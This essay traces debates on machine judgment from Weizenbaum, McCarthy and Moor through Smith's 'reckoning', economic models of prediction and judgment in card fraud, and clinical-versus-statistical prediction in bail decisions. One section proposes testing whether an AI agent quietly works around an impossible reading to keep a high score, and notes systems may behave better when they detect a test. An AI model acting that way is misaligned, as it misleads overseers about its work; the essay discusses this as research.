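Reading the memos, Arendt sometimes had the impression that somebody had let a computer loose in Southeast Asia. She was making a comparison, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned into an argument about real computers. In 1966 he had created ELIZA, a simple program that imitated conversation, and it troubled him that users believed it was intelligent. He titled his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. In *Judging Computation*, Berry (2024) lists Arendt on calculation among the ideas that Weizenbaum acknowledged in that book.

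One of Weizenbaum's Vietnam stories involves no computer. In the version in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. The scientists had made a moral judgment but left it out of their argument because they expected officials to listen only to proposals about means. Weizenbaum called this narrowing of argument the imperialism of instrumental reason.

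In his other examples, people did use machines. He wrote that officers who had no idea what went on inside their computers in effect let the computers choose which hamlets to bomb. When President Nixon bombed Cambodia in secret, the Pentagon programmed its computers to turn true reports of the raids into false ones for other officials to read. The Cambodian case is a poor example of a machine replacing judgment, because people had made the decision and wanted to hide it. It is a much better example of people avoiding having to answer for a decision, since officials who received the false reports could not challenge a decision they didn't know about.

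Weizenbaum claimed that some decisions are beyond computers because their understanding of people is limited. A computer acquires its knowledge through a different history from a human being's, so he thought its intelligence must remain "alien" in a certain range of human affairs. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own book to show that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become.

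Weizenbaum also had a more abstract argument, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises as a distinction between deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, and choosing, which takes judgment. In a passage that Berry quotes, he declines to call what computers do "judgment" because logic allows their calculations only one outcome. This is not very convincing. A court that would reach the same verdict every time it heard the same case can still be judging, and sometimes answering at random would not bring a machine any closer to judgment.

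Weizenbaum also claimed that people ought not to give computers certain decisions, even if computers can make them. He wrote that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and might sometimes get them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, took the book's subject to be the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do.

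Weizenbaum supported the moral claim with two different arguments. The first was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so nobody ought yet to give them tasks that demand wisdom. A wise computer would remove that objection, but not his objection to psychotherapy by computer. He feared that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that this would damage a whole culture's idea of what it is to be human. If someone said the treatment cured people, he would answer that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders.

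### Replies from McCarthy and Moor

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of the book, and he and Weizenbaum exchanged replies that April. *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976) argues that when the Defense Department or anyone else puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies with the assumptions, not with rationality. This answers part of Arendt's evidence, since the domino theory was a wrong assumption, but it doesn't address what disturbed her most, which was that officials had the correct facts and went on as before. Correcting an assumption requires framing, because somebody has to notice that the assumption has failed.

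McCarthy disputed the claim that a computer's different history would prevent it from understanding people. He pointed out that people who can neither see nor hear develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The example shows that understanding is possible without two major senses, but not that it is possible without a human body or a human family, since these people have both. A language model is a more direct test, because it has learned about human life from an enormous written record without living it.

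The two were closer on psychotherapy than their tone suggests. They agreed that neither people nor computers should do a task that ought not to be done at all, and that psychotherapy is sometimes worth doing. McCarthy thought work on a computer therapist was premature and had no program to recommend, but he asked what would be immoral about trying to make one, given the usual medical precautions for testing efficacy and side effects. They disagreed about whether it can matter who or what does a worthwhile task, apart from the results for the patient. A clinical trial could show whether patients end up thinking of themselves as objects, but it would be a poor way to measure a change in a culture's idea of humanity.

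Three years later, the philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is essentially an empirical question, and that for most kinds nobody yet knew the answer. He thought computers did make decisions, in the full sense that they work out the options, evaluate them and select one. His example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and adjusted its scoring through practice until it beat a champion.

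Moor proposed judging competence by the record of past decisions and the justifications offered for them. The record matters most where standards are clear. Somebody who regularly picks winning horses doesn't need to explain how, and statistical models have outdone experts by this measure in several fields. When standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, justifications matter more because it is hard to say which decisions were correct. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules linking conditions to conclusions and could explain how it reached its advice. Experts found that advice acceptable in 75 per cent of cases, although they sometimes disagreed about the right therapy. Moor thought that studying a computer's inner workings could help but wasn't essential, since we judge other people competent without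 looking inside their heads.

Moor used these criteria against Weizenbaum's claim that a computer must decide on unacceptable grounds. He thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat people better than anyone in their own community can, and a computer that never has an infection may choose the right antibiotic. Moor saw no reason a computer's grounds would have to be unacceptable if it one day supported its verdicts with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

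He also rejected three rules that would always bar computers from making decisions people want to make, decisions people make better, and decisions people cannot override. He challenged the third by imagining computers that drive much more safely than people, with accidents soaring whenever a passenger takes over. He argued that this would be a persuasive moral reason to prevent overrides.

Moor's one exception was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because we assess every other decision by those standards. He thought this would rule out very little, since people rarely change their basic goals. But small decisions also involve priorities. The ferry company's wave limit sets a priority between preventing injuries and not stranding passengers, and McNaughton's percentages were nothing but priorities. The exception rules out a great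 deal of ordinary automation if it covers all such priorities, but if it covers only the most general ones, a machine may make most of the value judgments. The exception would have changed nothing in Vietnam, because people had set the priorities.

Moor pointed out that nobody can sue a computer, so he held that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how good it is and why it is better than a person for the job. He expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking. His version of the worry about accountability remains however competent the computer becomes.

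### Reckoning and commitment

Moor's criteria concern what a system produces, but the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a system could produce impressive results without judging at all. He called what computers do "reckoning", by which he meant manipulating representations, perhaps with extraordinary power, without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. In his view, a system that judges must be directed at the world itself, know the difference between a thing and its own representation of it, and distinguish the actual from the possible and the impossible. It must also care about getting these distinctions right, because something is at stake. Smith's "judgment" is therefore a way of being engaged with the world, which he thought anyone would need in order to do the jobs of valuing,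 framing, applying and answering properly.

Smith owed much of this to the American philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland later explained commitment through chess. A player who sees a rook apparently jump over a pawn protests rather than simply recording a new kind of move, and checks whether she misread the board or somebody knocked it. If such things kept happening whatever she did, she would eventually have to give up the idea that this was chess. Similarly, a scientist who gets an impossible reading first suspects the instrument and in the end perhaps the theory. On this account, commitment means challenging what seems impossible and being willing to give up one's own picture of the world when it cannot be saved.

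In 2019 Smith argued that machine learning (programs that find patterns in large amounts of data) had succeeded at reckoning but was not on the way to judgment, and that none of the successors then proposed was either. He did not say that only humans could ever judge, but he concluded that people should rely on such systems only if they were prepared to take responsibility for the categories, the data and every inference.

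Smith's account of reckoning fits the Pentagon planners uncomfortably well. They knew the difference between their memos and the war, yet for years little that happened in the war changed what they wrote. People can therefore have the capacity for commitment without using it. To choose between a person and a machine for a job, one would also need to know how often people in that job meet Smith's standard, and what happens when they don't.

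The philosopher Daniel Stader argues that calculation can't replace judgment. If the two are as different as Arendt and Weizenbaum believed, it is puzzling how one could take the other's place, and a calculation has no purpose or meaning until somebody gives it one. A cook knows roughly what "a dash of salt" means in a recipe, but before a machine can bake the cake, a programmer has to decide how much salt to add, when, and where in the bowl. Even when a neural network finds patterns in unlabelled data without help, people have selected the data and decide what the patterns are good for. Kant held that applying a rule always takes something beyond the rule. Building on this, Stader argues that people can revise the framework they are judging within as they go along, whereas a computation keeps to the framework it was given. He wants developers to disclose the human judgments built into their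 systems, so that users can decide how far to rely on the results.

This is a useful correction to Arendt's slogan. McNaughton's 70 per cent was itself somebody's judgment, although readers of a memo could mistake it for a measurement. But Stader's argument shows only that people judged at some point before or after the calculation. It does not show whether anyone judged when the particular decision had to be made. Somebody must have decided what Weizenbaum's hamlet computers would count as an enemy presence, but Weizenbaum complained that the officers choosing the targets did not know what that person had assumed. The value judgments had been made earlier, and possibly nobody was checking whether the general pattern fitted the particular hamlet.

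### Ability and commitment in late 2026

Predictions about what computers would be unable to do have held up poorly. Moor quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1972 thought further significant progress in artificial intelligence "extremely unlikely". AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Moor noted in 1979 that computers were bad at puns, and gave the example that Columbus "had global recognition which no computer has ever had". A current language model can explain that pun. Moor's view has held up better than Dreyfus's because he left the question open.

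Moor's two kinds of evidence were a machine's record and its justifications. The record is as informative as ever where somebody can check the answers, but justifications have become less informative, which matters most for the fuzzy decisions where he relied on them. MYCIN's explanations cited the rules it had actually used. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and can be fluent and persuasive without describing what produced the answer. A superb theory of justice from a machine would therefore be weaker evidence of competence than Moor supposed, though a reader could still assess the theory on its merits.

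Part of Stader's contrast has also weakened. The baking machine needs exact quantities, but a language model can work with "a dash of salt", ask what the cook is making, and drop a category that doesn't suit the case. It still depends on people for its purposes, though they may now supply only one vague sentence. But people also get many of their purposes from parents, teachers and employers, so depending on earlier human judgments doesn't by itself distinguish machines from people.

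None of this progress refutes Smith, because his claim was about commitment. He had allowed that reckoning might become extremely powerful, and a proof can be correct even if the prover doesn't care whether it is. Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapists and Moor's ban on machines choosing our basic values also don't depend on how capable machines are. If anything, greater ability makes them more pressing, because people are more tempted to hand such tasks over. Evidence about patients or users could strengthen or weaken Weizenbaum's prediction that they would come to see themselves as objects, but it could not settle whether a defendant is owed a judge who has something at stake, which depends on what people owe one another.

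Commitment is different, because Haugeland's chess player suggests what to look for. An experimenter could give an AI agent a long task and plant an impossible result in it, such as a negative wave height from a gauge. The agent would have to give up a high score or leave the job unfinished if it stopped to investigate. The experimenter would check whether it stops anyway, whether it still stops when it has no sign that anybody will look, and whether it abandons its own earlier conclusions if the anomaly persists. It would be evidence for Smith's verdict if the agent quietly worked around the impossible reading, and evidence against it if the agent refused to let such results pass in many unrelated settings and accepted a lower score as a result.

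The evidence would not be conclusive either way. Developers can train a system to catch anomalies, and a system that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual. A defender of Smith could also argue that even a perfect record shows only skilful reckoning about what a committed agent would do. But if no behaviour could count as evidence of commitment, the concept could not help anyone decide which systems to trust, and it would be hard to apply to people too. Arendt had no access to the planners' inner lives. She based her conclusion that they had stopped judging on their failure to change the plans despite years of accurate reports.

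## The suspicious card payment: separating prediction from judgment

Arendt and Weizenbaum thought that calculation could push judgment out of a decision. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb instead treat judgment as an input to the calculation. They use "judgment" to mean only the act of valuing.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was honest or fraudulent, it would only need to know that approving is better in the first case and refusing is better in the second. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by approving a fraud. A fraud detector can supply the probability of fraud, but somebody still has to work out the two losses, which takes time and effort.

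### One prediction, two decisions

Whether the bank should refuse a payment depends on those losses as well as on the probability of fraud. The figures used here are illustrative and do not come from Agrawal and colleagues. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss from approving a fraudulent payment, and C the cost of refusing an honest customer, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. The average cost is then pL for approving the payment and (1 − p)C for refusing it. The bank should refuse when pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + L).

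Suppose the payment is for £500 and the bank would lose all of it to a fraudster. One bank thinks that refusing an honest customer costs £20, mostly in phone calls, so it refuses payments when the chance of fraud is above 20/520, or about 3.8 per cent. Another bank puts the cost at £100 because some customers will leave, so its threshold is 100/600, or about 16.7 per cent. If the detector reports a 10 per cent chance of fraud, approving would cost either bank £50 on average. Refusing would cost the first bank £18 and the second £90, so the first refuses and the second approves.

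A more accurate detector would make the banks' disagreement over C matter less often, though it would not settle which bank has the right value. The banks act differently only when the prediction is between 3.8 and 16.7 per cent, and a detector whose predictions were nearly always close to 0 or 100 per cent would seldom produce one in that range. The same formula could describe a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, although C and L are much harder to state in that case. Goldfarb and Lindsay's military model uses the same division between prediction and judgment.

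### The cost of thinking ahead

In their 2018 model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that a decision maker has to discover her payoffs by thinking, whereas textbook decision theory takes them as known. The model has two possible states of the world and two actions. The safe action yields S in both states. In each state, the risky action yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. The decision maker doesn't know in advance which it will be, but she puts the chance of R at v for each state.

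To find out, she has to think about one state at a time. Each period of thought succeeds with probability λ, and each period of delay multiplies the payoff by a discount factor δ. On average, thinking about one state leaves her with a fraction q of the payoff, where q = λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ). If she has an even chance of succeeding each day, and each day's delay reduces the payoff by a tenth, q is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91.

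Suppose the bank can take the safe action of holding an unusual payment and telephoning the customer, or the risky action of letting it through. Either the customer is making the payment while travelling abroad or a relative is using her card, and the bank has not worked out whether letting it through is wise in either case. S is 6, R is 10, r is 0, and all the chances are even. These numbers are also invented.

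Prediction alone doesn't raise this bank's average payoff. Even if the bank learns that a relative is paying, letting the payment through yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 5, so it still chooses the safe option, which yields 6. Judgment alone can help because the bank may discover that letting the payment through is better in both states, and then it doesn't need to know which state it is in. If thinking took no time or effort, this would raise the average payoff to 7. With prediction as well, the bank could choose the better action in each state, and the average would be 8.

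So prediction and judgment look like complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. Whether they are depends on how easy it is to think, as the model's formulas show when applied to these numbers:

| Fraction of payoff left after thinking about one state (q) | Best average without prediction | Best average with perfect prediction | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
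| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 6.08 | 7.20 | 1.12 |
| 0.94 | 6.35 | 7.52 | 1.17 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

When q is 0.70, thinking isn't worth the delay even if the bank knows the state, so prediction has no use. As thinking gets easier, prediction becomes more valuable because it lets the bank think only about the state that has come up. When q is above about 0.94, a bank without prediction also thinks about the second state if the risky action turns out well in the first. Better judgment then helps this bank more than it helps a bank with prediction, which thinks about only one state, so prediction and judgment become substitutes.

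Agrawal and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. In their abstract, they write that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, which is right about the lower limit but leaves out the upper one.

### Many kinds of payment

A real bank sees far more than two kinds of payment. If the risky action has an even chance of being best for each kind, it is best for both of two kinds one time in four, but for all of ten kinds only about one time in a thousand. A bank that can't tell the kinds apart will therefore usually fall back on a default.

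Agrawal and colleagues add a detector that identifies some states exactly and can't distinguish the rest. Each additional state it learns to identify raises the return to judgment, because it is now useful to work out what to do in that state. If the world gets more complicated and the detector doesn't improve, the returns to both prediction and judgment fall.

The bank can automate a decision when the detector recognises the state and someone has specified in advance what to do in it. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that, with prespecified judgment, the machine would handle common states, such as a small payment at the customer's usual supermarket, because people have had plenty of chances to decide what to do in them. It would also handle very rare states, because it can't identify them and nobody knows of anything better than the default, which is easy to program. People would handle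 the states in between, which the detector can recognise but which come up too seldom for anyone to have settled them in advance, such as a large payment to an auction house by a customer who has just inherited money.

This result is surprising because one would expect people to keep the strangest cases. It makes sense if the aim is to maximise the bank's average payoff and thinking about unidentified cases is a waste of time. But strange cases are also where exceptions turn up, like the timesheet of the lathe operator in hospital. If the bank programs a default for all of them, nobody does the job of applying, and the model doesn't include this as a loss.

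Better detection at first gives people more decisions to make, because it moves states out of the default group and into the middle one. Somebody may then study those decisions, find a pattern, and program that too. Whether better prediction increases or reduces human judgment depends on which of these happens faster, and the model doesn't determine which does.

### Good news, bad news and attention

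Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that the decision maker has a rough idea of the payoffs but may miss a hidden opportunity that makes the risky action better than it looks, or a hidden cost that makes it worse.

A bank with no fraud detector might hold every unusual payment. Its staff gain nothing by finding another reason for suspicion, because the payment would be held anyway. They help only when they find a reason to let one through, for example that the customer is paying a hospital abroad. Once the bank has a good detector, it lets most honest payments through without their help. The staff are now useful when they find a reason to stop one, perhaps because the customer is making the payment herself but a swindler on the telephone has told her to. Better prediction therefore makes spotting hidden opportunities less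 valuable and spotting hidden costs more valuable.

For someone equally good at prediction and judgment, the two are complements only if the risky action's possible loss, relative to the safe action, is more than twice its possible gain (S − r > 2(R − S)). Card fraud probably meets this condition, because a bank earns a small fee on a payment and may lose the whole sum.

The two 2018 models also give different results on whether better judgment favours accurate or frequent predictions. In the chapter, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better judgment makes accurate predictions more valuable relative to frequent ones. In the companion paper, they find that better judgment of hidden costs can favour more frequent and less reliable predictions, because a person who catches hidden costs limits the damage from a false all-clear. A bank would need to know which model better fits its situation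 before relying on either result.

The companion paper also explains why people may leave a decision to a machine even when they could have improved it. A supervisor who monitors more kinds of decision gets worse at judging each of them. She should therefore concentrate on those where a hidden cost or opportunity would matter most and let the machine's prediction decide the rest. Agrawal and colleagues say the machine then has "real authority" over those decisions, although she keeps formal authority. If high-stakes decisions become more common, she should narrow her attention further, so she may leave more kinds of decision to the machine in a more complex environment.

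Her choice is sensible, because looking at every payment would do more harm in the important cases than good in the others. But suppose she is formally responsible for ten thousand payments a day and looks at two hundred. If a customer asks about one of the other 9,800, she can't explain the decision from her own knowledge of the case. She may have divided her attention as well as possible and still be poorly placed to answer for most of the decisions she is responsible for.

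### Learning the cost of a refusal

Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, largely agrees with the chapter in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019). Prat gives the example of a university that uses AI to choose applicants. The AI can predict an applicant's grades from past records, but the university doesn't know how admitting people with high grades affects its long-term goals, such as producing successful and ethical graduates. Prat concludes that analysing big data can't solve the problem of judgment. But part of this example is a prediction problem, since a long enough record might show whether high grades lead to successful careers. The university would still have to judge how much it should care about success compared with ethics, because no record could show that.

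Prat also points out that fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the detector. Before introducing a new detector, the bank has to consider how they will react to it, and it has no data on that yet. Prat says this makes judgment more complex, but by the chapter's definitions it looks more like a very hard prediction problem, because the bank's losses from each outcome are the same as before.

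A more serious objection is that the threshold formula can be run backwards to infer values from past decisions. Suppose the bank's reviewers have for years refused £500 payments when the chance of fraud was above 10 per cent and approved them when it was below. Then C/(C + 500) equals 0.1, so the reviewers have acted as if refusing an honest customer costs about £56. Even if they never thought of that figure, a machine could estimate it from their decisions and apply it to new payments, which would make valuing a prediction task.

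In the chapter, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could do this job. They wrote that AI had no way to work out a person's payoffs, apart from some rudimentary experiments in closed environments. But in the companion paper they acknowledged that each time somebody intervenes because of a hidden cost, the machine gets an example, and with enough examples it could learn when such costs arise. They expected privacy and the rarity of some events to limit the number of examples, and they warned that workers might sabotage training meant to replace them.

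Goldfarb has since accepted that "with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment", in a Justified Posteriors podcast interview titled *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*. He credits the idea to Prat, who wrote nearly the opposite in a published comment. Goldfarb adds that people's judgment can change over time, and that nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

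A further difficulty is that choices depend on beliefs as well as values. The reviewers who refuse payments at 10 per cent might distrust the detector and believe the real chance of fraud is 20 per cent. In that case, their decisions imply that a wrongful refusal costs £125. The record of approvals and refusals would be the same either way, so the machine would need other evidence, such as the reviewers' own estimates of the risk.

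Past choices may also be bad. If the reviewers were quicker to refuse customers with foreign names, a machine that learned from them could infer that annoying those customers harms the bank less. By predicting the reviewers' judgment accurately, it would reproduce their prejudice. Somebody still has to decide whether the bank should follow the values reflected in those choices. If nobody does, the reviewers will have unknowingly set the bank's policy while handling individual payments.

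### Umbrellas, text messages and reasons

The model starts from lists of states and actions, so somebody must have done the framing already. Suppose an employee at one of the two banks suggests texting the customer to ask whether the payment is hers, which costs £2 and always gets a correct answer. When the chance of fraud is 10 per cent, both banks should send the text, because their other options cost at least £18 on average. Whether a wrongful refusal costs £20 or £100 no longer matters for this payment. Neither a better detector nor a better estimate of C would have produced the suggestion.

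Goldfarb's interviewers, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, asked him about a related problem. A crowd carrying umbrellas used to mean rain, until protesters in Hong Kong began carrying them as a symbol. An automated sprinkler that treated umbrellas as a sign of rain would stay off, and the plants would die. Goldfarb called this a failure of prediction. In his view, judgment is deciding whether the possible damage justifies getting a better forecast, looking outside, or running the sprinkler anyway.

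This distinction is coherent, and it explains how people can prepare for surprises they can't foresee. It doesn't explain how anyone notices that umbrellas no longer indicate rain. In the formal model, even the states the detector can't tell apart are listed and have probabilities, whereas nobody had listed the protest as a possibility.

Fradkin objected that an AI system with internet access could look up the weather forecast or read the news, and might handle the situation better than many people. Goldfarb replied that deciding how much effort to spend on getting the answer right is a matter of judgment, and Fradkin suggested that the AI might already have that judgment. If so, a machine could take over part of both the framing and the valuing, since it would be deciding which mistakes are worth the effort to avoid.

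The model also leaves out explaining a decision to the person it affects. A bank can include the cost of handling complaints in C, and perhaps the cost of fines. But a customer who asks why the bank refused her card wants a reason, and raising C doesn't give her one. It only makes the bank less likely to refuse her card next time.

Answering the customer's complaint is even harder when the bank buys its detector from another company. Goldfarb warns that an organisation choosing an AI vendor delegates to that vendor much of its understanding of what matters, and he advises managers to decide what they want before they talk to one. He thinks a few model builders have extraordinary power because AI spreads their judgment so widely, but that people remain responsible for the resulting decisions. The customer will complain to the bank, whose staff may not know how the vendor weighed wrongful refusals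 against fraud.

### The account since 2025

Goldfarb says he did not anticipate in 2018 how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He now thinks *Prediction Machines*, the book he wrote with Agrawal and Gans, put too little emphasis on the unexpected uses people would find for cheap prediction. But he still regards AI, including generative AI, as a prediction machine at its core, according to an article from the Rotman School of Management in Toronto, where he is a professor.

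The theory itself changed more when *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divided judgment into two abilities. Payoff judgment, much like judgment in the earlier theory, means knowing which action to take in a given state. Opportunity judgment means recognising that something is worth starting or improving. Someone writing with a language model uses opportunity judgment to find things worth writing about and payoff judgment to tell whether the draft serves its purpose.

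In the 2025 model, better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable. They usually make payoff judgment more valuable too, unless people respond by reducing their effort so much that they succeed less often. Opportunity judgment covers some of what framing does. The employee who thought of texting the customer had it, and so does a designer who sees that a product needs rethinking rather than another small refinement. But the model represents this ability as the probability of finding another opportunity, and does not describe how people find one.

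Agrawal and colleagues also use the model to work out what is lost when judgment is specified in advance. They assume that an automated system has only a fraction of the judgment a person would bring to the task. A small shortfall in ability can lead to a proportionally larger shortfall in results. Suppose a person has an 80 per cent chance of finding each further improvement and stops the first time she fails. She will find four on average. A system with nine-tenths of her ability has a 72 per cent chance each time and will find about 2.6. It has to be much cheaper or more reliable than she is to make up the difference.

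They count financial fraud detection among the early successes of automation, because the judgment it required was minimal and stable. The 2018 chapter used card fraud to show why judgment is necessary. Both claims can be true if the bank works out its losses once and applies the same figures to millions of payments. Deciding on C may be difficult, but the bank doesn't have to repeat this for every customer.

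Agrawal and colleagues also argue that better tools could make full automation less attractive, because they make the people who use them more productive. This conclusion depends on the automated system staying the same while the tools improve. But a language model can either assist a person or run unsupervised, so the same advance may improve both uses. If the unsupervised system becomes flexible quickly enough, the argument no longer holds.

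The 2025 account also leaves open whether machines can judge. In the introduction, Agrawal and colleagues write that generative AI provides aspects of both types of judgment, but in their formal model both are abilities of the person, which the tool doesn't change. Goldfarb says in the interview that machines built to serve people will always depend on people's judgment about what people want. That would leave people with only part of the valuing. A customer can tell the machine how much she hates having her card refused, but somebody or something else must decide how much her annoyance counts against the bank's losses.

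## Bail decisions: comparing judges with a statistical model

When someone has been arrested and his trial is weeks or months away, a judge deciding on bail must choose whether he waits at home or in jail. If she releases him, he may miss his court date or commit a crime. If she detains him, he may lose his job although no court has found him guilty. How much risk she should accept depends on how bad each mistake would be, as it did when the bank decided whether to hold a payment.

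Many American courts give the judge a risk score for each defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the system used in a large mid-Atlantic city. Defendants collect points for factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and being on parole. The points add up to two totals, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and each total is converted to a score from 1 to 6. The system recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrests, about 16 per cent of defendants. The judge may override the recommendation for any reason.

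The score replaces the judge's prediction. The recommendation also replaces some of her value judgment, because whoever set the cutoff between 5 and 6 decided how much risk the city should accept. The judge still has to apply the general pattern to this defendant, and she is responsible for the order. Bail is a good setting for studying how judges apply general patterns to individual cases, because researchers can examine what happened when judges departed from the score.

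### Clinicians and formulas

Researchers compared experts with formulas long before courts had computers. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Burgess. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided.

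Psychologists call the psychiatrists' method clinical prediction, because a person weighs the information mentally. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a formula or table combines the information and always gives the same answer for the same facts. Those facts can include an expert's impressions. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock, and some items were psychiatrists' opinions of the patient's character. Among the 139 patients who did not improve, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for 85 per cent, and the psychiatric staff did so for 49 per cent.

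In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. He scored one for the clinicians, but a critic soon showed that it should have been a tie, so the formula had done at least as well in every study. William Grove later led a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 136 comparisons from health care and human behaviour. In Grove and Meehl's count, the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly" meant a gap roughly as large as that between 60 and 50 per cent correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more.

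In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent, depending on how each study was summarised. The well-known counts of 64 studies for formulas and 8 for clinicians are therefore the most favourable to formulas. A separate review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate.

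Formulas seldom predict worse than clinicians, but often they only do as well. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less, which is reasonable if a prediction is all that anyone wants from the clinician. They also left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction. That kept the comparison fair, but it means the count doesn't measure how well clinicians recognise the cases they can't predict, which is a useful skill.

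Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as a statistical algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but the algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told immediately after each answer whether they had been right. Bail judges don't get immediate feedback either, and they never learn what the people they detained would have done if released.

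### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he built a simple formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings. The formulas were fitted without the patients' true diagnoses, yet they were generally more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, even on new cases. Their advantage on this task therefore did not come from being fitted to more outcomes than any clinician has seen.

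Consistency can explain this. A psychologist may give the same score less weight on Friday than on Monday because she is tired or her previous patient was unusual. The formula applies her average weights every time.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let m be the correlation between the formula's ratings and the truth, and let R be the correlation between the formula's ratings and the psychologist's. Let c be the correlation between the truth and her departures from the formula. Her own correlation with the truth is then

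Rm + √(1 − R²) × c.

Suppose R is 0.8 and m is 0.4. If her departures are pure noise, c is zero and her accuracy is 0.32, which is lower than that of the formula built from her own ratings. If the departures contain real insight, she can match the formula's accuracy, and c only has to reach about 0.13. Most of Goldberg's psychologists did not manage this, which suggests that their departures contained very little information.

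The weights matter less than one might expect. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* argues that even formulas with weights chosen by intuition, or copied from a clinician, do better than the clinician's unaided intuition. But consistency only removes noise, so a model of a judge keeps her prejudices, just as a model of the bank's reviewers would keep theirs.

### The professor with the broken leg

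Meehl himself made the best-known argument for letting people depart from a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the sample used to derive it.

The broken-leg example works because the fact is easy to verify and almost everyone with a freshly broken leg stays at home. Few facts about a defendant are both so easy to check and so predictive. A judge should probably ignore a defendant's low risk score if he has a one-way ticket abroad for the next morning, but she may feel just as sure, with much less reason, about one who seems shifty on a video link. Of the four jobs, noticing a broken leg is part of applying, and a person can do it badly by missing real exceptions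 or by seeing exceptions that aren't there. The example shows that people can be right to override a model, but we need evidence to know how often they are.

### A simulation with New York's defendants

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the most influential comparison for bail. It used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases required a decision on release. Judges released just under three quarters of them. The paper's algorithm combined many small decision trees, each of which sorts defendants by yes-or-no questions about their age, charge and record.

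The main outcome the model predicted was failure to appear in court. Judges in New York are supposed to base their decisions on this risk. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes it as hard to predict, even for experienced judges. When Kleinberg and colleagues write of "crime" in their main results, they mostly mean missed court dates.

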